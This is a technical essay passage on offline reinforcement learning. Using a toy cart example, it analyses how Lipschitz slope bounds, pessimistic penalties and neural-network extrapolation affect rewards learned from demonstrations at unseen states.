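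A stricter baseline requires every unseen state to score below the worst demonstrated state. Staying among demonstrated states is then always better than staying outside them permanently, but a short trip outside can still increase the total reward. Suppose the cart could get from 1 m/s to 4 m/s only through one step in an unseen state with reward p. Staying at 1 m/s is worth 50, while crossing is worth p + 0.99 × 200 = p + 198. The policy crosses unless p is below −148, even though the worst demonstrated reward is 0. This is why penalties in offline reinforcement learning are on the scale of values, which add up rewards over many steps. The stricter baseline also penalizes harmless states. For example, 2.5 m/s is missing from the log too, so it would have to score below standing still.

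The zero point of the reward matters when continuing an episode is compared with ending it. Jiang and Xie represent the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Blondé and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 once the agent reaches such a state. Both conventions give the end a value of 0, so adding a constant to the other rewards can change which policy is best.

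Lowering a reward everywhere can push a policy toward the accident that pessimism is supposed to prevent. Suppose the cart tips over at 6 m/s, which ends the episode. Under the original rewards, accelerating from rest until the cart tips is worth about 7, while reaching and holding 4 m/s is worth 195. If we subtract 10 from every reward received before the episode ends, tipping over is worth about −51 and holding 4 m/s about −805, so the policy crashes the cart as quickly as it can to stop the losses.

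Blondé and colleagues use the reward −log(1 − D), which has the opposite bias. It is always positive, so continuing is always better than ending the episode, even when the agent is far from the demonstrations.

Even when the zero and the scale are fixed, a cautious learner may either maximize its worst possible return or minimize its worst possible regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy. Jiang and Xie show that these two goals can lead to different choices. Suppose option A returns between 0.4 and 0.6 and option B between 0.2 and 0.8. A learner that maximizes the worst return chooses A. The worst regret is 0.4 for either option, but tossing a coin between them halves it to 0.2, so a learner that minimizes the worst regret tosses the coin.

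Regret has an advantage for inferred rewards because shaping does not affect it. Shaping changes the return of all policies from the same start state by the same amount. Multiplying the reward by a constant still multiplies regret by that constant, so comparing regret across many candidate rewards requires a common scale.

### PURPLE, a "pessimistic" reward that keeps the ranking

Blondé and colleagues use "pessimistic" in a different sense. Their add-on PURPLE ("Pessimistic" Reward Preconditioning Enforcing Lipschitzness) replaces the learned reward r with κr, where 0 < κ ≤ 1. In the version their theory covers, κ may vary with the time step but not with the state or action.

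With κ = 0.5, a reward of 2 becomes 1, but a reward of −2 becomes −1. The method lowers positive rewards and raises negative ones, as Blondé and colleagues themselves note. For a constant κ, the factor comes out of the sum that defines the value:

κr₀ + γκr₁ + γ²κr₂ + … = κ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Every policy's value shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The value of holding 10 m/s falls from 500 to 250 and that of holding 4 m/s falls from 200 to 100, so the cart still tips over. The comparisons with the three baselines don't change either, because multiplying by κ preserves the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero. A κ that varies over time can change the ranking by altering how much early and late rewards count, but it still treats demonstrated and unseen states alike.

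PURPLE reduces the reward's Lipschitz constant from δ to κδ, and the bound that Blondé and colleagues derive for the slope of the value function falls by the same factor. The smaller slopes are useful for stable training, but PURPLE produces them by shrinking the whole reward toward zero.

Blondé and colleagues tested a different version, in which κ depends on the state and action. They train a model of the environment's dynamics and reduce κ wherever the model's predicted next state changes steeply with its input. In one simulated task, Hopper, the agents earned about the same return as without PURPLE and kept to regions where the model was less steep. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover this version.

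This variable κ can change which policy is best, so it comes closer to pessimism. But it responds to steep dynamics rather than to missing data. The dynamics may be abrupt at a well-recorded contact with the ground, and the model may be quite flat in a region it has never seen. Since κ stays positive, a positive reward never falls below zero.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

In offline reinforcement learning, "conservative" usually means pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains value estimates to be low for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets a version of CQL as a penalty based on an implicit measure of uncertainty. This measure is the policy's probability of an action divided by the action's share of the data, minus 1. If the policy chooses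 an action half the time and the data contain it a tenth of the time, the measure is 4. It is 0 when the two frequencies are equal, and it grows without limit as the action's share of the data approaches 0. With neural networks, the method may behave differently from this formula.

Ji and colleagues use "conservative" in its physics sense. They work with diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and correcting it step by step. The corrections form a vector field, which assigns a direction and size of change to every candidate action. The field is conservative if it is the gradient of a single scalar function, called a potential. Otherwise the implied preferences can be circular, with action A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Ji and colleagues rule this out by training a network that outputs one number and taking its gradient.

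Any differentiable reward network with a single output has a conservative gradient field in this sense, however highly it scores unseen states. The cart's straight-line reward is an example. Ji and colleagues also prove that the restriction can tighten an upper bound on the field's error outside the training data. But they measure squared error, which is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size.

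## Why a slope bound does not fix the direction

A slope bound limits how far the learned reward can move between two states, but the reward may move up or down. The argument that this can leave a policy unprotected has four premises:

1. The bound limits the absolute difference between two rewards, so it restricts rises and falls equally.
2. The training loss depends only on the rewards at the states in the training data.
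3. At an unseen state, the reward can therefore take any value in a range set by the data and the bound. Far from the data, this range extends above every demonstrated reward.
4. A policy search moves toward states where the learned reward came out high.

If all four claims hold, a policy may leave the demonstrations for an unseen state even though the reward obeys the bound everywhere. The claims about the bound and the range are mathematical facts, but those about the loss and the search describe common methods and have exceptions.

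### Rises and falls count the same

If a reward r satisfies |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of states, then −r satisfies it with the same L, because reversing both signs leaves the absolute difference unchanged. Petrakis (2018), in *McShane-Whitney Extensions in Constructive Analysis*, gives the general rule that any real multiple of a Lipschitz function is also Lipschitz.

The usual ways of enforcing the bound also treat r and −r alike. A gradient penalty is the same for both because their gradients have equal lengths. Reversing the signs in the network's last layer turns r into −r. The reversed weights stay within the symmetric range [−c, c] used in weight clipping, and their singular values, which spectral normalization constrains, do not change. None of these methods favors a reward that decreases away from the data over one that increases.

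An obvious objection is that −r doesn't fit the demonstrations. The cart's reward at 4 m/s is 2, and its negative is −2. But the demonstrations stop at 4 m/s, and above that speed it is possible to reverse only the change in the reward. These two rewards agree at all five demonstrated speeds and never have a slope steeper than 0.5:

- r(s) = 0.5s at every speed, which gives 5 at 10 m/s.
- r(s) = 0.5s up to 4 m/s and 4 − 0.5s above it, which gives −1 at 10 m/s.

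If the true reward for tipping over at 10 m/s is −1, the true reward and the straight-line reward both obey the bound and fit the data.

Some constraints specify a direction. *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (Beliakov, 2026) describes a method that can force a fitted function to increase in one part of its domain and decrease in another. A designer who knew that the cart's reward never increases with speed above 4 m/s could impose that constraint, and the learned reward at 10 m/s could then be at most 2. This would add a fact about carts that is in neither the recordings nor the slope bound. With hundreds of state coordinates, few designers would know the right direction for each one.

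### What the training loss depends on

A typical loss is a sum or an average over the training samples, so two reward functions that agree at every sample have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

The discriminator in *Wasserstein GAN*, called the critic, is a useful test because training pushes its scores for good and bad samples as far apart as the slope bound permits. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) uses such a critic, with a slope of at most 1, as the reward for imitation.

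Suppose a critic for the cart receives expert speeds of 3.8, 4 and 4.2 m/s and a poor driver's speeds of 1.8, 2 and 2.2 m/s. It has to maximize the average expert score minus the average poor score. Each expert speed is exactly 2 m/s above a matching poor one, so with a slope bound of 1 the difference in averages cannot exceed 2. The critic f(s) = s reaches this maximum. Any other critic that reaches it must also rise at a slope of 1 all the way from 1.8 to 4.2 m/s. Above 4.2 m/s it can do anything the bound permits:

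| Critic above 4.2 m/s | Average expert score | Average poor score | Difference | Score at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Stays flat | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Turns and falls | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1.6 |

All three critics are optimal. The objective favors a critic that rises from 2 to 4 m/s, and it has no term that penalizes a rise above 4 m/s.

A gradient penalty on lines between the two sets of samples wouldn't distinguish between these critics, because every sampled point lies between 1.8 and 4.2 m/s. Sampling at higher speeds wouldn't help either, because the two-sided penalty with a target slope of 1 would penalize the flat critic but not the rising or falling one.

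Petzka and colleagues make the same point in passing when they label an optimal critic's scores at a handful of samples and remark that "the values at these points is all that matters". In their two-dimensional example, even the scores at the samples are only partly fixed. An optimal critic's scores for a real sample and its matched generated sample must differ by exactly the distance between the two samples. But both scores in one matched pair can shift together, up or down relative to the other pair's, by as much as √2 − 1, or about 0.41, without breaking the bound or lowering the objective.

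Mathematicians call the solutions of this kind of problem Kantorovich potentials. Ford (2026), in *Quantitative Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials*, proves that they are unique up to an added constant when one of the two distributions has a suitably connected support. This uniqueness holds only almost everywhere on the two distributions, so it does not fix the potential away from the data. The theorem also requires a smooth transport cost, such as squared distance, so it does not cover the plain distance used in the Wasserstein critic's problem.

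In one experiment, *Wasserstein GAN* trained a critic to separate samples from two bell-shaped distributions and found that it "can't saturate" and converges to a linear function, whereas an ordinary discriminator flattened out. This helps image generation because a generator whose samples are far from the real ones still gets a clear signal about which way to move. But a linear function that rises from the generated samples to the real ones keeps rising past them, so it scores points beyond the real samples even higher.

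Unbounded scores have caused trouble in robotics. *HumanMimic* (2023), which trains a humanoid robot to move like recorded people, used a Wasserstein critic D and the reward e^D. Early in training, the critic's scores for the robot's own movements quickly became large negative numbers, so the reward was almost zero and the policy failed to learn natural motion. *HumanMimic* fixed this by adding a soft limit on the critic's output, which the slope bound had not supplied. The scores in that case were too low, but the same formula magnifies high ones. If D rises at a slope of 1 over a distance of 6, e^D grows by a factor of about 403.

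The premise about the loss does not hold when the agent can still act in the environment, because the agent keeps adding its own samples to those the critic learns to score low. If it tried 10 m/s, the rising critic would no longer be optimal. Samples from a learned dynamics model can have a similar effect offline. In both cases, the correction comes from new samples that the critic is trained to score low, and the slope bound only spreads their effect to nearby states.

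### The two envelopes

The bound and the data together determine exactly which rewards are possible at an unseen state. Let the demonstrated states be x₁, …, xₙ and their fitted rewards y₁, …, yₙ. For an unseen state x, the bound requires |r(x) − yᵢ| ≤ L · d(x, xᵢ) for each i, which is the same as

yᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ) ≤ r(x) ≤ yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ)

Each demonstrated state thus supplies a lower limit and an upper limit. The reward has to respect all of them, so it lies between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

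maxᵢ (yᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ)) ≤ r(x) ≤ minᵢ (yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ))

The left side, taken as a function of x, is the lower envelope, and the right side is the upper envelope.

This range would be empty if one state's lower limit were above another's upper limit. Petrakis shows why that cannot happen. If the demonstrated rewards obey the bound among themselves, then yᵢ − yⱼ ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ). The direct distance from xᵢ to xⱼ is never longer than the detour through x, so

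yᵢ − yⱼ ≤ L · d(xᵢ, x) + L · d(x, xⱼ)

Rearranging gives yᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ) ≤ yⱼ + L · d(x, xⱼ), so no lower limit exceeds any upper limit.

So far this concerns a single unseen state. Choosing a value from the range separately at every state could produce a function that breaks the bound. The McShane–Whitney theorem shows that the envelopes satisfy it. McShane published the result in *Extension of range of functions* (1934), and Hassler Whitney published it in a footnote the same year. *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (Gutev, 2024) gives a modern statement: both envelopes match the data, both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L over the whole space, and every other function with these two properties lies between them.

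The upper envelope obeys the bound because each term yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ) is a cone that opens upward from a data point with slope L. Moving from x to z changes the height of each cone by at most L · d(x, z), so the minimum of these heights, which is the envelope, changes by no more than that. The envelope passes through the data because the cone at xⱼ has height yⱼ there, and no other cone is lower at that point. Gutev notes that the lower envelope equals minus the upper envelope of the negated data, so it needs no separate proof. This symmetry between the highest and lowest possible reward reflects the sign symmetry of the bound.

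Every value in between is possible too. Any weighted average of the two envelopes,

r(x) = t · upper(x) + (1 − t) · lower(x), with t between 0 and 1,

also fits the data and obeys the bound. Changing t moves the reward at an unseen state through the whole range without changing it at any demonstrated state.

Exploration algorithms use the same bound to support optimism. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) describes methods that derive upper bounds on value from Lipschitz assumptions and stay optimistic where they are uncertain. The Lipschitz assumption can therefore justify either visiting an unfamiliar state or avoiding it.

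### Working out the cart's range

At 10 m/s, the demonstrated speeds give these limits:

| Demonstrated speed (m/s) | Reward | Distance to 10 m/s | Limits with L = 1 | Limits with L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | −8.5 to 9.5 | −4 to 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | −7 to 9 | −3 to 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7 | −5.5 to 8.5 | −2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 to 8 | −1 to 5 |
| All together | | | −4 to 8 | −1 to 5 |

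With L = 1, the reward at 10 m/s can be anything from −4 to 8. With L = 0.5, it can be anything from −1 to 5, and the straight-line reward of 5 is still possible.

A bound of 0.5 is the tightest these data can satisfy. Beliakov computes the smallest possible bound as the largest ratio |yᵢ − yⱼ| / d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of data points. For the cart, every pair gives a ratio of 0.5.

Very small neural networks can compute both envelopes for the cart. A single linear unit computes 0.5s, which is the upper envelope for L = 0.5 at every speed from 0 to 10 m/s. Adding one ReLU unit, which outputs the larger of 0 and its input, gives 0.5s − max(0, s − 4), which is the lower envelope.

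*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) proves a more general result for finitely many data points in the unit cube whose coordinates are fractions with a power of two in the denominator. If the values at those points obey the bound, some ReLU network matches them exactly and has the same Lipschitz constant over the whole space. Dividing the cart's speeds by 16 puts them in this form, and 10 m/s can be added as another data point with any reward in its range. So for each of those rewards, some network fits the data, obeys the bound and gives that reward at 10 m/s.

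Hong and Kratsios also show that, for a single input variable, a small ReLU network can fit the data with straight segments and stay constant beyond the first and last points. For the cart, that network would give every speed above 4 m/s a reward of 2. These theorems establish which networks exist, but not which one training finds.

### When an unseen state can outscore every demonstration

The cart's rewards lie on a line, which makes its range easy to compute, but no such pattern is necessary for an unseen state to come out on top. Let D be the distance from x to the nearest demonstrated state. Every term in the upper envelope consists of a demonstrated reward, which is at least the lowest one, plus L times a distance, which is at least D. Hence, as Gutev observes,

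upper(x) ≥ (lowest demonstrated reward) + L · D

If L · D is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest demonstrated rewards, the right side exceeds the highest demonstrated reward. The upper envelope is a reward function that fits the data and obeys the bound everywhere, so at least one permitted reward function gives x a higher reward than every demonstrated state.

Reversing the signs in the same steps shows that the lower envelope gives the unseen state x a lower score than every demonstrated state. At such a distance, the data and the slope bound therefore allow x to be either better than the best demonstration or worse than the worst.

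The cart's rewards have a spread of 2. With L = 1, the condition holds at speeds more than 2 m/s from the data, or above 6 m/s. With L = 0.5, it holds above 8 m/s. These thresholds are cautious because they assume that the nearest demonstrated state has the lowest reward. The cart's nearest demonstrated speed actually has the highest reward, so with either value of L, the upper envelope exceeds 2 at any speed above 4 m/s.

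One version of the condition does not depend on L. If the demonstrated rewards obey the bound, their spread is at most L times the largest distance between two demonstrated states. So for any positive L that fits the data, L · D exceeds the spread whenever x is farther from the data than any two demonstrated states are from each other. The cart's demonstrated speeds are at most 4 m/s apart, and every speed above 8 m/s meets this condition.

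If the true reward also obeys the bound and the fitted rewards are correct at the demonstrated states, the learned and true rewards at x can differ by up to 2 · L · D. Each is within L · D of the reward at the nearest demonstrated state, but one may be above it and the other below. At 10 m/s with L = 0.5, the learned reward can be 5 when the true reward is −1, an error of 2 × 0.5 × 6 = 6.

### Shrinking L and bounding the state space

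A smaller L seems a natural response, since the range at 10 m/s narrows as L decreases. Below 0.5, however, the cart's reward can no longer fit its data. Beliakov describes a smoothing method for this case, which changes the data values by the smallest total amount that makes them consistent with the chosen bound. Applied to the cart's rewards, it gives:

| L | Fitted reward at 4 m/s | Possible rewards at 10 m/s |
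|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 to 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 to 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With L = 0.25, the fitted rewards at the five speeds are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. This understates the difference in reward between standing still and driving at 4 m/s by half, yet still allows a reward of 3 at 10 m/s. That is twice the best demonstrated reward, compared with 2.5 times at L = 0.5. For every positive L, the permitted range at 10 m/s extends above the fitted reward at 4 m/s. At L = 0, the reward is the same at every speed and gives no basis for choosing between them.

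*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) faces this limit when it trains a network with a slope bound to evaluate sequences of advertising bids, using only logged data. According to a footnote, the network cannot fit those data if the bound is too small. Besides the bound, the method uses a second constraint to keep new sequences statistically close to good ones from the log.

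Lowering the bound only outside the data does not make the reward pessimistic there. Even if the bound forced the slope to zero at all speeds above 4 m/s, tipping over at 10 m/s would earn the best demonstrated reward of 2, the same as driving safely at 4 m/s. To favor 4 m/s, the reward must fall at higher speeds, which requires a nonzero slope.

In a bounded state space, the learned reward cannot rise without limit, but it can still exceed the best demonstrated reward by up to L times the distance from the data to the farthest reachable state. The cart's top speed is 10 m/s, so with L = 0.5 the excess is at most 3. The cap can be high when a state has many coordinates. If an input consists of 393 numbers between −5 and 5, two inputs can be 10 × √393 ≈ 198 apart, so with L = 1 their rewards can differ by 198.

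A designer can also cap the reward directly. Gutev notes that cutting off a Lipschitz function at a fixed minimum and maximum preserves its slope bound. If the designer cuts off the cart's reward at 0 and 2, the lowest and highest demonstrated values, no unseen speed can score higher than 4 m/s does. But the straight-line reward is then exactly 2 at every speed above 4 m/s, so those speeds again tie with 4 m/s.

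### Taking the midpoint

When the data permit a range of values, the middle seems a reasonable choice. Beliakov defends it because the average of the two envelopes has the smallest possible worst-case error, given as L times the largest distance from any state to its nearest data point. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also proves that this average is optimal, and gives the worst-case error as half the largest gap between the envelopes.

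At 10 m/s, the midpoint is (−4 + 8)/2 = 2 with L = 1 and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 with L = 0.5. Both equal the reward at 4 m/s, because that speed sets both the upper and lower limits, which lie equally far above and below its reward. The midpoint thus gives unseen states beyond the edge of the data the same reward as the state at the edge. If that state is the best one demonstrated, the unseen states beyond it tie with it.

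The midpoint is safer than the upper envelope because it can never exceed the highest demonstrated reward. At every state, the upper envelope is at most L · D above that reward, and the lower envelope is at least L · D below it. But the midpoint can still overestimate the true reward. With L = 0.5, the true reward at 10 m/s may be anywhere from −1 to 5, so the midpoint of 2 may be as much as 3 too high or too low. Worst-case error weights both mistakes equally, although only an overestimate can lead the policy to choose that speed.

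Choosing the lower envelope instead would make the reward fall with distance from the data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) similarly subtracts a penalty proportional to distance to obtain a lower bound on value. In both cases, the subtraction is an additional step that is not part of the slope bound.

### What the search does with an excess

The width of the range matters because a policy search selects the continuations that rise and avoids those that fall.

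*Wasserstein GAN* describes an extreme form of this selection in image generation. When the discriminator is fixed, the best generator produces only the points that the discriminator scores highest. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this by updating the discriminator as the generator changes. A policy trained on a fixed offline reward is like a generator trained against a fixed discriminator, except that the environment limits which states the policy can reach.

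Reversing the slope of the reward doesn't help if the policy can move both ways. Suppose the cart could also drive backward at up to 10 m/s. The straight-line reward gives 5 at 10 m/s forward and −5 at 10 m/s backward, and the reversed reward gives −5 forward and 5 backward. Any reward that changes linearly rises in one of two opposite directions, and a policy that can move in either direction will choose the one in which the reward rises.

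A constraint on the policy can keep it away from regions where the learned reward may be too high. The advertising system's second constraint does this by keeping new bid sequences near the logged ones, where the evaluator is more accurate. The reward may still be too high far from the logged sequences.

Without such a constraint, even a small excess can be enough, because the policy collects it at every step. With γ = 0.99, an excess of ε per step that lasts forever adds 100ε to the value. The agent will give up a good deal in the short term to obtain it. Suppose the cart is holding 4 m/s for a reward of 2 per step, and that reaching a certain unseen speed would first cost it several steps with no reward at all. It gains by making the change after k such steps if

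γᵏ · (2 + ε) > 2

With γ = 0.99 and the straight-line reward, this gives:

| Unseen speed (m/s) | Excess per step | Extra value once there | Most zero-reward steps worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 22 |
| 10 | 3 | 300 | 91 |

At 4.2 m/s the cart is barely outside the data, and its reward is only 5% higher than at 4 m/s. The policy would still go without reward for up to four steps to reach that speed, or up to 48 steps with γ = 0.999.

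The slope bound limits this accumulation. If two policies stay in states a distance d apart forever, their values differ by at most L · d/(1 − γ). For 4 and 10 m/s with L = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × 6 × 100 = 300, the same gap that the straight-line reward produces. Blondé and colleagues study a related effect they call "compounding variations", in which differences in reward build up over time into much larger differences in value. They show that these can explode when nothing limits how much the reward varies, so they regard a slope bound as necessary. The bound keeps the value differences finite, but it allows a policy that leaves the demonstrations to gain 300 as well as to lose 300.

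## How trained networks behave outside their data

At an unseen state, the demonstrations and the slope bound allow any reward between the two envelopes, but training produces only one. Research on extrapolation offers two rival accounts, one in which the network's output tends to continue in a straight line and another in which it tends to drift toward a constant.

### Straight lines beyond the data

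A ReLU network joins together a finite number of linear pieces. Along any straight path away from the data, it eventually enters its last piece and stays linear from there on. This fact alone does not tell us how soon that happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate. They consider points tv on a ray from the origin, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. For any h > 0,

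f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥ · h as t → ∞

Here βᵥ is a constant slope that depends on the training data and the direction. To bring the average slope within ε of βᵥ, t only has to grow in proportion to 1/ε.

The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. In this regime, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Reversing the sign of every label therefore reverses the sign of βᵥ, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

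Finite networks behave similarly. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on simple nonlinear functions, such as quadratics and cosines, with up to eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they fitted straight lines to the network's predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the data and continuing outward over a distance ten times the data's range. In more than 96% of cases, the R² was above 0.99, where 1 means a perfectly straight line.

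Experiments in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) provide evidence that βᵥ equals the slope at the edge of the data, which the theorem does not establish. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne fitted ReLU networks to a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the standard network typically continued the trend it had near the boundary. For the cart, continuing the trend gives the straight-line reward of 5 at 10 m/s.

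The trend can also be downward. If the fitted reward had peaked at 1.5 at 3 m/s and dropped to 1 at 4 m/s, the same rule would give 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 at 10 m/s, below every demonstrated reward. That would be pessimistic, but only because the fitted reward happened to be falling where the demonstrations ended.

When the input has many coordinates, the data have an edge in many directions, and the reward may rise past the edge in some of them. Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolate even a linear function badly when the training data don't cover all directions, for example when one coordinate is 0.1 in every training example. Demonstrations often have a nearly constant coordinate, such as the skid angle, which a careful driver keeps close to zero.

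A network with a bounded slope can still extrapolate linearly. Spectral normalization, for example, limits the steepness of the last linear piece to L, but that piece can either rise or fall.

### Other activations and layer normalization

Many modern networks use GELU units instead of ReLU. A GELU unit multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its output approaches x when x is large and positive, and 0 when x is large and negative, so one might expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other.

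Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a trained network's output usually grows on both sides of its training data. They trained a network with 64 GELU units to fit x² between −3 and 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 had negative weights and grew to the left. Far from the data, the network's slope was +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so its output rose in both directions, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. Across several widths and random seeds, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, and the output flattened on the left.

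If x² were a reward, the best training inputs would be −3 and 3, each with a reward of 9. A policy maximizing the GELU network's output would choose inputs as far past these as it could, in either direction.

A network with sigmoid hidden units behaves differently because each unit levels off on both sides. In the same test, the sigmoid network's output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output was bounded, but it reached more than twice the highest value in the training range.

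Layer normalization also limits how much a network's output can grow. It rescales a layer's outputs for each input so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which stops a very large input from producing very large activations. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer, anywhere in an infinitely wide network, keeps the expected output within a finite limit for every input. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the output leveled off soon after the inputs left the training range. The limit applies to the absolute value of the output, so the plateau may be high or low.

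A policy still favors actions outside the data if the learned function levels off at a high value there. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes a test on four robotics datasets with a policy that chose the actions with the highest learned value. The recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum possible size, while the policy's actions averaged 95% to 99% without layer normalization and 94% to 99% with it. The policy chose actions near the limit in both cases, though these networks estimated values rather than rewards.

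### Drift toward a constant

The rival finding comes from networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that predictions often move toward a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

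f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

The yᵢ are the N training labels and ℓ is the loss. For squared error, f* is the mean label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, f* is the share of each class in the training labels.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three losses, using convolutional networks and transformers. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurring photographs of faces. Others were natural, with networks trained on photographs of objects having to classify sketches of them, and networks trained on skin images from one country being given images from another. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Its score is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal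 constant.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias that is the same for every input. After training, the matrices respond strongly only in the few directions that training features occupy. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each layer shrinks them further, and the biases then determine most of the output. When the researchers computed the output of two trained networks with the features at a late layer set to zero, it was close to the optimal constant, the fixed output that minimizes average training loss.

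*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) offers a theoretical parallel. It proves that a network that makes predictions from tables of examples gives the same prediction for all sufficiently distant queries. The proof assumes that the network's attention to the training examples stops depending on the query, and this assumption nearly implies the conclusion.

The drift toward a constant has exceptions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues altered images of digits with a standard adversarial method, which changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered images were less like the training data, but the predictions moved farther from the constant, and the features grew instead of shrinking. Speckled "impulse" noise had a similar effect on a network that estimates age from faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated rough texture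 as wrinkles.

The adversarial exception matters most for learned rewards because a policy search, like an adversarial attack, selects inputs for their effect on the output. It may select the states where the drift does not occur, so results from random corruptions are weak evidence about those states.

### Reconciling the two findings

Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings. Networks with few inputs, no normalization and an unbounded output tend to diverge, while those with high-dimensional inputs, normalization layers or an output confined to probabilities tend toward a constant.

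Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because Kang, Setlur and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks without it. The kind of shift probably matters too. Xu and colleagues tested inputs far out along straight lines, whereas a blurred or redrawn photograph still has ordinary pixel values. Kang, Setlur and colleagues prove part of their explanation for ReLU networks without biases, in which doubling every input coordinate doubles the output. A nonzero output would therefore grow without limit as the input is scaled up, but their theorem only considers inputs of length at most 1.

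Ziomek and colleagues prove that outputs explode under a condition that rarely holds in very high dimensions, where most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular. For inputs that are unfamiliar but not large, their theory predicts an almost constant response.

Because the cart's state is a single number, its learned reward is more likely to extend linearly outside the training data than to drift toward a constant. If the state were a camera image, the reward would be more likely to drift toward a constant, at least for images that nobody had selected for a high reward.

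### Applying both to the cart

The mean of the cart's five fitted rewards is 1. At 10 m/s, the two accounts give:

| Extension | Reward at 10 m/s | Below the nearest demonstrated reward (2)? | Below the worst demonstrated reward (0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | no | no |
| Drift to the mean | 1 | yes | no |

Both rewards are within the range of −4 to 8 that a slope bound of L = 1 permits, and if the true reward for tipping over is −1, both are above it.

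Drift to the mean is the safer of the two. Holding 10 m/s is then worth 100, against 200 for holding 4 m/s, so the policy gains nothing by leaving the best demonstrated speed. But 10 m/s, which is not in the data, still scores the same as 2 m/s and higher than 1 m/s or standing still.

Drift to the mean passes the nearest-state test here only because the nearest demonstrated speed also has the highest reward. If the cart could roll backward at 6 m/s, the nearest demonstrated state would be standing still, which has a reward of 0, and drift to the mean would give the unseen state a reward of 1. Drift to the mean lowers the reward near demonstrated states with above-average rewards but raises it near those with below-average rewards.

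The average also depends on how often each state appears in the data. If 80% of the samples were at 4 m/s and 5% at each of the other speeds, the mean would be 1.75, and the default would be higher than the reward at four of the five demonstrated speeds. Good demonstrators spend most of their time in good states, so a default learned from them will often be high.

For a discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and agent samples, the optimal constant output is D = 0.5, which gives a reward −log(1 − D) of about 0.69. If the discriminator falls back to this constant on an unfamiliar state, that state gets a higher reward than a familiar one it has correctly learned to reject, where D and the reward are both near 0.

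### The labels make the default cautious

Kang, Setlur and colleagues give an example of a useful default. In their task, an agent sees an image and either names one of ten classes or abstains. It receives +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network learns to predict the reward of each option, and the agent picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −4. Always choosing the same class is right for one image in ten, so its average reward is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, compared with 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the agent's predicted rewards approached these averages and it abstained more often. On four datasets, it increasingly outperformed an ordinary classifier as the shift grew. The classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

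The caution comes entirely from the reward labels. If the reward for a wrong answer were −0.1, the average reward for naming a class would be (1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.01. This is slightly better than the reward for abstaining, so an agent that reverted to the constants would guess rather than abstain.

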